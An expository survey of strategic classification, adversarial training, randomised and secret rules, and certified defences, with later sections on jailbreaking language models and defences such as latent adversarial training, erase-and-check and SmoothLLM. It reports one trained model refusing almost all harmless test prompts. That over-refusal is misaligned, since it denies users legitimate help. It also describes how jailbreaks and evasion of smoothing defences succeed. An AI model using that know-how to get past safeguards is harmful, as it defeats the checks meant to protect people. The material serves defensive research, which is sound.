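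Sundaram and colleagues examined linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. If a given change takes everyone the same effort, the amount of data needed to learn a rule stays modest. In that case, the best rule can be computed quickly when every unqualified person wants acceptance more than any qualified person does, but the problem is NP-hard for general preferences. If the same change can take some people more effort than others, a finite sample is no longer guaranteed to be enough, even with only two features.

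Training a neural network adds a practical problem because the developer has to keep re-estimating users' responses as the network changes. If the rule is linear and costs depend on distance, users move straight to the boundary when it is close enough to be worth reaching. There is no such formula for a neural network. A common shortcut is to assume that users maximise the network's numerical score minus their costs, but this predicts that some users will move further past the boundary than they need to, and that others will stay where they are although they could have moved and been accepted.

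Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, search instead for the lowest-cost change that gets an applicant accepted by the network and costs less than acceptance is worth. Their method penalises violations of these two conditions, adjusts the penalties during the search, and discards the result if it still violates either one. On a public credit dataset, an ordinary neural network was 73.6% accurate on unaltered records and 50.0% accurate after these changes, no better than chance. Training against the changes raised accuracy on altered records to 54.3% but lowered it on unaltered records to 62.5%. Given these results, the retrained network is more accurate overall only if more than about 72% of applicants manipulate their data whenever they would gain from it.

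Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, also changed the training. Earlier methods compute users' responses and then adjust the network as if those responses were fixed. The new method accounts for how each adjustment would change the responses. On nine datasets with simulated manipulation, its accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below ordinary training to 4.8 points above it. It was the most accurate of four methods on six datasets and tied for first on one. On another, it reached 64.5%, while a simpler method with the same search for responses reached 86.0%.

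These tests used one type of neural network and only manipulations that two search methods could find. Geary and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no solution to social burden. Hardened models reject some people who would never have thought of manipulating their data and who now have to do so to get a correct decision.

Instead of predicting how users will respond, an institution could retrain the model whenever they adapt and wait for it to settle. Retraining can give users a reason to supply misleading data deliberately, and even if they don't, the model may not settle. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are later used on. Researchers in this field measure the strength of this feedback with a number ρ, which combines how far the data move when the model changes with how strongly training responds to the data. If ρ is 0.5, a change of 10 units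 in the model leads to a change of at most 5 at the next retraining and at most 2.5 at the one after, so the model settles.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum, a problem with no known fast method. This holds even if the model minimises a simple squared error and the data shift in proportion to changes in the model. Developers can bring ρ below 1 by penalising complex models more heavily, but that may remove the useful stable points.

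For strategic classification, they show that even a local optimum, a rule that the Jury cannot improve by changing its decision on any one point, is hard to find in general. They leave open whether stable rules are hard to find in Hardt and colleagues' original game. All these hardness results concern the worst case. The results make it very unlikely that one fast method works for every population, but a particular lender's problem may still be easy, as the loan example was.

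### Computed users and real ones

Most experiments on strategic classification calculate how users would respond instead of observing them. A formula or search method determines the behaviour of the spammers in Hardt and colleagues' tests, the applicants in those of Góis and colleagues, and the users in both studies by Geary and colleagues. Such tests can show that a method works when people behave as assumed, but not that people behave that way. The Kenyan phone experiment is an important exception, because its participants could earn money by changing their habits.

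Other studies with real people suggest that users are less rational than the standard model assumes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, participants tended to underestimate the weight of a decision rule's most important feature and overestimate that of its least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. *Beyond Rational Illusion* found that a model with behavioural biases was better than the rational model at predicting how people manipulated their features in hiring and medical scenarios.

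An institution can lose as well as benefit when users are bad at gaming its rule. An applicant who raises their score from 610 to 645 and mistakenly stops short of the cutoff has paid 0.7 and gets no loan, and the lender loses a good customer. *The Double-Edged Sword* gives conditions under which qualified people stop short while unqualified people do more than they need to and are accepted. Under those conditions, the institution would be better off with perfectly rational users.

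Users may also respond to a rule in ways its designer did not consider. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) shows this by modelling writers who decide how much of a task to give to a language model and how much to edit the result. A detector penalises any text with too much of some trait, such as stylistic habits typical of language models. Writers know the threshold and weigh the quality of the text against the penalty and their own effort.

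In this model, a detector can make some people use AI more. A writer's own prose may contain enough of the suspicious habits to trigger the detector. Without a detector, she would write the text herself, because the AI's version has even more of these habits. Once there is a detector, she has to edit them out of either version, so this drawback of the AI matters less and she may choose it for its better arguments. Harsher penalties do not prevent this, but it cannot happen if editing is impossible or if the trait the detector looks for makes the text better.

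Detectors can also lower quality. Some writers give up the AI's help and produce weaker arguments, and if the detector looks for polished prose, writers may add typing errors. The only consistent effect in the model is that adding a detector never increases the trait it looks for.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in computer-science abstracts posted on arXiv from 2013 to 2025. For each of nine overlapping three-year periods, they counted how many of the 100 words whose frequency had changed most had become more common and then less common. Far more style words followed this pattern from 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier period, while words about research topics changed much less. This large-scale evidence of real behaviour fits the idea that authors started to remove words that readers associate with AI. But newer language models may also use those words less, and we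 cannot tell from these data which explanation is right.

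## Training a model against worst-case inputs

A lender who scores applicants on a single number can calculate by hand how they will respond, but the developer of a neural network usually can't, because the network has thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Adversarial training instead uses a computer search to find inputs that make the network fail.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a minimax problem for image classifiers. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss L measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make. The developer looks for

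min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images. In game terms, the developer commits to θ, and the adversary then picks the most damaging permitted change δ for each image.

Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner part is an attack. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their search began at a random point within those limits and ran for seven rounds. In each round, it calculated which direction of change in each colour value would raise the loss, moved the value 2 steps that way, and pulled back any value that had left the permitted range. This procedure is called *projected gradient descent*. The outer part is ordinary training, in which the developer adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, then starts a new search against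 the adjusted network.

The second step might not make progress, since the adversary will change its attack as soon as the network changes. But by Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, a small adjustment that lowers the loss on the current worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss itself. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only approximately worst inputs, but in these experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

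### What a weak search hides

If the search always found the true maximum, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network, but a real search can miss damaging inputs. To see how often this might happen, Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were all close together, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better. This is reasonable evidence, but a rare and much worse input could still exist where the search never looked.

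Networks trained against weaker searches fail badly against stronger ones. The search that needs the least computation moves every colour value the full permitted distance in a single step. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a network against this one-step attack. By the end of training, the network correctly classified 94.2% of images altered by the same attack, but only 1.5% of those altered by a ten-step search with the same limits and 0.0% of those altered by a stronger standard attack.

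One warning sign was that the network did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, where it was only 75.4% accurate. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern and explained that the one-step attack produces such a restricted set of alterations that a network can learn to recognise them. A developer who tested this network only with the attack used in training would have thought it almost invulnerable.

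Even a good search for worst-case inputs can overestimate a model's worst-case accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step search used in training and 45.8% against a twenty-step version. Each number is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

The choice of S also limits the result, because the formula covers only changes within that set. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and permitted changes of up to 0.3. It was 89.3% accurate against their strongest attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply when attackers could go slightly beyond 0.3. The developer cannot make S too large either, because an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, and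 no classifier can then tell what it used to show.

### When best responses go round in circles

Danskin's theorem justifies small adjustments to the model. A developer might instead collect the current worst-case inputs, retrain the model fully on them, and repeat. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses in this way may never converge, even for a very simple model.

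Their model is a linear classifier that predicts class +1 if the weighted sum of the features is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Suppose one feature averages 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1, so its weight should be positive. The adversary may shift the feature by up to 0.5 in either direction, always starting from the original data. The table shows class +1; class −1 is the same with the signs reversed.

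| Round | Current weight | Adversary's shift | Shifted mean | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.5 | 0.7 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | negative |

In the first round, the adversary shifts the feature so far that it indicates the wrong class, and the refitted classifier gives it a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, which makes it more informative than it ever was, and the classifier returns to a positive weight. The two filters and the two attack styles cycle in the same way.

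Any feature whose mean is no larger than the permitted shift behaves this way, and Balcan and colleagues call such features non-robust. A feature with a mean of 0.8 would be safe because its mean would still be 0.3 after the worst shift, so its weight would not need to change sign.

The game does have an equilibrium. Suppose the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.2, so that it averages zero in both classes. The feature then carries no information, so the classifier's best weight for it is zero. At that weight, the adversary gains nothing from a different shift, so neither side can gain by changing its choice. Balcan and colleagues prove that such games always have an equilibrium, that it puts zero weight on every non-robust feature, and that all equilibria give the same classifier. They assume that the features are independent within each class and that their means are symmetrical, as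 in the example.

A substantial share of the total weight stays on the non-robust features in every round if there are enough of them, the permitted shift is more than twice the mean of each, and training penalises large weights strongly enough. Fluctuations in these weights can then do real harm, whereas a few small fluctuating weights would do little. In a simulation, one robust feature predicted the class correctly 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features together identified it almost perfectly. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data but had no protection against the permitted shifts.

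A formula gives the worst shift for a linear classifier, so the developer can put the adversary's reply directly into the training objective. Training then accounts for how the attack will change as the classifier's weights change, which makes the developer a Stackelberg leader. In the simulation, this gave 70% accuracy with or without an attack. The method lowered accuracy without an attack by 30 points, but it protected against the attack, which the alternating method never did.

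The proof assumes that both sides respond perfectly in every round, so it is less clear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Balcan and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. When the alternating method made only one small adjustment per round, it was about as robust as the method that anticipates the attack. With two adjustments, its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. Standard adversarial training makes one small adjustment at a time, so it is closer to the one-adjustment case. The result is more worrying for a team that gathers a batch of successful attacks, retrains until the model handles all of them, and only then looks for new ones.

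### A loss that misleads the attacker

Another weakness of the minimax formula is the quantity that the two sides maximise and minimise. The developer cares about the number of errors, but a gradient-based search cannot use that number, because a tiny change to an image usually leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the *cross-entropy*, which depends on the probability p that the network gives to the correct label. Measured as −log₂ p, it is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong.

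The defender can reasonably minimise a loss in place of the error if the loss is an upper bound on the error, because lowering the loss then also limits the error. Robey and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not justify the attacker's use of the same loss, since raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

An attacker on a network with ten classes might be able to bring about one of two outcomes. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one other class gets 0.09 and the remaining eight get 0.10 each. The prediction is correct but has very low confidence, and the loss is 3.18. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong one gets 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 1.03. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first outcome and misses the chance to cause an error. The developer then trains on that harmless input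 and concludes that the image is safe.

Their remedy gives the two sides different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the change to the image that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one, and then keeps the most successful of these changes. The difference in scores is positive exactly when the network errs, so an attacker who maximises it also maximises error. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the images the attacker finds. The underlying contest over errors remains zero-sum, but the two objectives no longer add up to zero.

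As an attack, the new method came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading robust classifiers, even though AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, ran for more steps and from more starting points. In training, correcting the flaw in the usual formula improved stability but did not make the best network harder to fool. Ordinary adversarial training reached 46.7% accuracy against a ten-step search, then declined to 39.9% as training went on, a problem known as *robust overfitting*. The new method peaked at 45.7% and finished at 45.4%. Against a stronger attack, the best versions of the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, at 44.4% and 44.3%.

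### From pixels to text

All of this relies on a set S of small changes that preserve an input's meaning, and text has no natural equivalent. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the user is still asking for the same thing, because adding "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. Text also comes in separate units called tokens, so a search cannot adjust them gradually and has to try out replacements, which is slow.

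Some researchers instead define S by position, letting the attacker add a fixed number of freely chosen tokens to the end of a prompt. This definition is precise enough to train on, but it covers only one way of disguising a request.

*Latent adversarial training* moves the attack inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the model's activations. These can change by small amounts, just as pixels can. Write f for the layers before the point of attack and g for the layers after it. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

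min over θ, max over δ, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The expression is low when the model assigns a high probability to the harmless answer and a low probability to the harmful one. The adversary looks for a shift δ that reverses this, and the developer then adjusts the model to resist it. That implementation limited the shift to a length below 6, applied the attack at four points in the model, and ran each search for 16 steps of projected gradient descent.

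Training against these shifts may protect a model from wordings nobody has thought of, if many different jailbreaks disturb the activations in similar ways. But nobody knows which prompts correspond to a limit of 6 on an internal shift. Some shifts within the limit may correspond to no text that a user could type, and some jailbreaks may move the activations further than the limit allows. The objective also has no term for harmless requests, and unless the developer adds one, a model can score well by refusing everything.

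Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared latent adversarial training with their own method, which trains an attacker alongside the defender. They tested both on harmful prompts already wrapped in known jailbreaks and measured attack success as the share that drew a harmful response. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

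| Model | Training | Attack success | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 25.9% | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latent adversarial | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 27.8% | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Latent adversarial | 2.5% | 0.552 |

The safety gains are large, but the Llama model complied with only one of the 250 harmless prompts. It still answered 82% of a different set of harmless requests that were phrased to look like jailbreaks, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Its score on a general test of following instructions fell from 24.7 to 9.7.

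These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who had little reason to tune latent adversarial training carefully. Liu and colleagues themselves describe it as sensitive to details such as which layers to perturb, and the much milder result on Qwen suggests that the settings suited Qwen better than Llama. The near-total refusal on Llama is therefore weak evidence about what the method can achieve when well tuned, but it strongly suggests that a developer who looks only at attack success can ruin a model without noticing.

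### Model size and training compute

Mądry and colleagues found that robustness takes a bigger network than ordinary accuracy does. When they trained small networks against a strong search, the networks gave the same answer for every image. For photographs, later gains have been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that extra computation improved results less than it does in standard training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% and projected that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with further scaling, compared with close to 100% without an attack.

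The most thorough study of language models is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). It mainly covers models adapted for classification tasks such as spotting spam, with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Attack success is the share of correctly classified texts that the model gets wrong after the attacker adds a short string of tokens. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million.

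Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added the successful and unsuccessful attempts to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of pooled and clean texts. Keeping old attacks in the pool should also discourage the cycling that Balcan and colleagues describe, because the model cannot fit the latest attack by losing its resistance to the previous one. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it under 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more.

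The protection did not extend far beyond the attacks used in training, which always added text at the end. When the attacker inserted the text nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation each side needs. For a model of a given size, if the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker can keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. If both sides keep doubling, the attacker's success rate therefore rises. Moving to a larger model shifts the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually need more computation than defence. This is an extrapolation from classifiers that are small by current standards, and it assumes attackers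 keep to the kind of attack the defender trained on.

A user with a ready-made jailbreak may not have to join this race. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak chat models on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed rose twentyfold for a gradient-based search but less than threefold for stock templates. Both increases are partly due to the larger model needing more computation to run. Within ten attempts per request, the search succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model and 73% against the large one, while the templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

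Further training did not reliably help either. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after preference training, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Even safety training had mixed effects. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, it cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, but the rate for the gradient-based search rose from 36% to 67%.

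## Randomised rules, undisclosed rules and certified bounds

Adversarial training produces one fixed model, which attackers can study for as long as they like. A defender can make this harder by choosing at random among several models or by keeping part of the decision rule secret. Alternatively, the defender can assume that attackers know everything about the defence and try to prove that certain changes to an input will never alter the decision.

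### When mixing classifiers helps

In the two-filter example, randomising helped because each filter was weak against a different style of attack. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies the same effect in classifiers that face infinitely many possible attacks.

Suppose a classifier labels everything to the right of a boundary as positive. The attacker can move each example a short distance, but prefers not to make changes that achieve nothing. The attacker's best response is to push nearby positive examples over the boundary and leave the distant ones alone. The strip just to the right of the boundary then contains no positive examples, so the defender's best response is to relabel it as negative. This moves the boundary, so the attacker's old changes are no longer the best response. Pinot and colleagues prove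 that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other in this game.

The attacker's slight reluctance to make pointless changes matters to the proof. Without it, the attacker might push every example as far as possible towards the boundary, and the defender may then have no reason to move the boundary. That outcome is a trivial equilibrium.

The same work shows that for any single classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a mixture was 55% accurate against an attack adjusted to it, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network. A defender who has to commit to one classifier can still look for the one with the lowest worst-case error.

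*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomise too. In its opening illustration, half of all examples are negative and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and +1. The defender has two classifiers. One labels only the point at −1 positive and the other labels only the point at +1 positive, so each is wrong on a quarter of the examples.

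An attacker who can move every example by up to 1 makes either classifier wrong every time. If the defender tosses a coin for each example, the attacker can still defeat both classifiers on the positive examples by moving them to 0. But the attacker has to guess which way to move the negative ones, and guesses wrong half the time, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker always moved them to the right, a defender who noticed could switch to the left-hand classifier and cut the error rate to 50%. The attacker therefore has to toss a coin as well, and then neither side can improve on 75%. (A classifier that called everything negative would be wrong only half the time, so the example applies only to a defender restricted to these two.)

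The general result concerns the order of moves. Let μ be the defender's probability distribution over classifiers, and Q a distribution of altered inputs that the attacker can produce. Meunier and colleagues prove that

min over μ, max over Q, of E[loss] = max over Q, min over μ, of E[loss].

The defender moves first on the left and second on the right. The difference between the two sides, called the *duality gap*, is zero, so the defender loses nothing by announcing the probabilities first. This extends von Neumann's result from finite games to games with infinitely many classifiers and attacks.

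The theorem allows the attacker to know the probabilities but not which classifier will handle a given input, and it assumes the attacker can move each input only within a fixed distance. The loss must also be bounded and *upper semi-continuous* in the input, which roughly means that an attacker who can get arbitrarily close to some level of damage can also reach it. Under these conditions, strategies exist that come as close to equilibrium as desired. An exact equilibrium needs further conditions, which hold, for example, when the defender has finitely many classifiers.

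The theorem doesn't imply that mixing classifiers always helps. If the two classes are far enough apart, one fixed classifier can be optimal. Mixing also helps little if the same altered input fools every classifier in the mixture, as often happens with networks trained in similar ways.

### Computing the mixture

Finding the best mixture is much harder than proving that it exists. The attacker's half of the problem is usually NP-hard, so Meunier and colleagues assume a procedure that solves it to within an error of δ. With L fixed classifiers and a loss between 0 and M, their algorithm then comes within

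2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the best mixture after T steps. For four classifiers and a loss of at most 1, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 1,600 steps, and every step needs a nearly optimal attack on the whole dataset.

This guarantee does not apply when the classifiers also have to be trained. With two networks, a practical version on CIFAR-10 took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and with four networks it took about twelve times as long. It improved accuracy under attack by a little over one percentage point, far less than the 13 points in the earlier experiment, although the two studies used different attacks and training methods.

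Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, adjust the networks and their probabilities together. They prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of their method approaches an equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In practice, they approximate this version with a small number of networks.

All these experiments used images or simple artificial data. A developer mixing four large language models would have to train and serve all four, and would need a good way to search for worst-case text. The theory therefore gives the developer a reason to randomise but no practical way to find the best probabilities.

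### Random decisions about people

Randomising also changes applicants' behaviour by reducing what they gain from altering their data. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two grades. Half the applicants have the high grade and are qualified, and the rest have the low grade and are unqualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking the high grade. Any fixed rule is right only half the time. If it accepts the high grade, all the low-grade applicants will fake it, and the institution has no higher grade to require.

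Suppose instead that the institution always accepts the high grade and accepts the low grade half the time. Faking then raises an applicant's chance by 0.5, which is no more than faking costs, so nobody fakes. Accuracy rises to 75%, because the only error is accepting half of the unqualified applicants.

In the earlier loan example, a fixed cut-off of 650 made no mistakes, so randomising can't improve its accuracy, but it can reduce the effort of qualified applicants. Suppose there is one applicant at every score. With a cut-off of 650, the qualified applicants below it together put in effort worth about 25 times the value of a loan. The lender could instead let the chance of approval rise by just under 0.02 per point, from 0 at about 575 to 1 at about 625. Gaining a point takes effort worth 0.02 of a loan, slightly more than the added chance of approval is worth, so nobody would try to raise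 their score. The lender would make about 12.5 wrong decisions.

Braverman and Garg define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus the effort of qualified applicants. By that measure, the random rule has half the losses of the fixed one, though a lender who cares only about repayment would still prefer 650. They prove that when looking better takes effort and looking worse takes none, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to change their data.

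Random rules are also hard for an institution to keep to. Once nobody is faking, it could make better decisions by applying an ordinary cut-off. The same analysis shows that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. If applicants expect the institution to give in, they will start to fake again. The law may also require the same decision for applicants with identical data. Finally, someone who can apply to several lenders gets several chances at a favourable random decision.

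An institution can avoid some of these problems by limiting itself to noisier data, which is easier to commit to than having good data and ignoring it. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, noise improves accuracy and makes it more equal between groups that face different costs. However, all their results concern a single feature, and none involves real applicants.

### Keeping part of the rule secret

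An institution can also publish several possible rules without saying which one it will use. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a coding interview that will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one would have to prepare for the other, and for some this takes too much effort.

The model assumes that users change their features only if they would then satisfy every rule on the published list and acceptance is worth the effort. A longer list therefore discourages more people from changing their features. This helps the institution if those people are mostly unqualified but hurts it if they are mostly qualified.

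On artificial data with two features, a linear classifier that ignored strategic behaviour was 62.9% accurate after users responded, and one that anticipated their responses was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with a list of two rules and 99.2% with three. Lists do better because the region that all their rules accept is bounded by several straight lines, so it can separate groups that no single line can.

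Hiding only the cut-off does much less. A lender does this when it publishes its credit formula but keeps the pass mark secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding the cut-off has the same effect as making every change harder for users, so it can't raise the highest achievable accuracy.

A moderate amount of secrecy usually worked best. In tests on US employment records with simulated responses, accuracy stopped improving once the permitted uncertainty reached a moderate level. When developers trained a rule for full disclosure and added uncertainty afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%.

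If an institution's list of possible rules is otherwise unchanged, adding another rule can only increase the social burden on qualified people. But in one set of simulations where the institution chose its rules and the list together, the burden first fell as the list grew, then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators could limit how much an institution hides without requiring it to publish everything.

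The case for transparency is partly practical. An institution that publishes its rule can predict how people will respond and prepare, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. If it keeps the rule secret, it has to guess what people believe the rule is. Secret rules also tend to leak, and Braverman and Garg add that the public increasingly expects such rules to be transparent.

Probing threatens secrecy more directly. If the institution uses the same hidden rule for everyone, each decision eliminates every listed rule that would have produced a different decision. An applicant who may apply once a year learns slowly unless applicants share their results, but a chatbot user can try a new wording every few seconds. Hikri and Rosenfeld model users who respond only once, so their results don't show how long secrecy would help against repeated probing.

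Fresh random draws hold up better against this kind of learning, but they don't stop a user who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

### Certifying a decision by majority vote

A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular decision. The best-known method for images is *randomised smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. Two nearby images produce largely the same range of noisy copies, so their vote shares can't differ much, whatever the classifier does.

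Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the next most common one. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the majority answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

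This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.64 lets an attacker change one of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 colour values by 0.64, or all of them by about 3 steps out of 255. The attackers in the previous section could change every value by 8 steps, so this limit doesn't cover them.

More noise does not always give a larger radius, because the classifier also makes more mistakes. If doubling σ to 1 lowered p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52. Computation also limits the radius, since the defender has to estimate these probabilities from a sample. If 100 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of at most 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, that maximum rises to 1.6.

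With enough copies, smoothing nearly always gives the same majority answer, so the defender is in effect committing to one fixed rule. The randomness hides nothing from the attacker, and the certificate holds even if the attacker knows how smoothing works.

### Certificates for added text

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so certificates for language models rely on deleting, altering or hiding pieces of text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method, erase-and-check. To guard against an adversarial string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a request, a filter checks the whole request, then the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to its last 20. It blocks the request if any version looks harmful.

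If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original harmful request, so a filter that detects the original will also block every such extension of it. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which was 92% when Llama 2 was the filter and 100% for a smaller model trained for the task. At a limit of 20 tokens, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of safe requests.

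The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. The table shows how many versions of a 100-token prompt the filter has to check if the attacker may have added up to 20 tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 5 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues also offer quicker variants, one of which detected more than 90% of attacks from a gradient-based search while checking only 30% of the shortened versions. These variants lose the guarantee, because they may skip the version that is the original request.

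### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted majority voting to prompts. Attack strings found by automated search often stop working if a few characters change, so their defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. They describe the loss of ordinary performance as small but not negligible.

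The certificate for SmoothLLM depends on the assumption that the attack's added string is *k-unstable*, meaning that it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the formal version, and the rest of the proof calculates how likely the random changes are to hit at least k characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell steadily as more characters changed, but didn't drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

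success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replaced "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimated ε from the curve.

In the paper's example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them from the attacker's string, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. On the curve, the attack's success rate is below 5% after six changes to the string. About 98% of copies will have at least six changes there, so a single copy defeats the attack at least 93% of the time (0.98 × 0.95). With ten copies, a majority vote defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

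This calculation treats 5% as the chance that any given string survives the changes, but the curve is an average over many attacks. If one string in twenty survived every change and the others survived none, the average would also be 5%, but adding more copies would not stop the strings that survive. An attacker would look for such strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the altered copies, and they say their curves may not hold for other models and attacks.

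*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) added a repair step. After disrupting each copy, the method corrects its spelling, paraphrases it or otherwise rewrites it, so that the model doesn't receive garbled text. This adds a rewriting step to each of the N calls to the model.

Their guarantee applies to any defence that takes a majority vote. If α is the probability that the model refuses a single altered copy, the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

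α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

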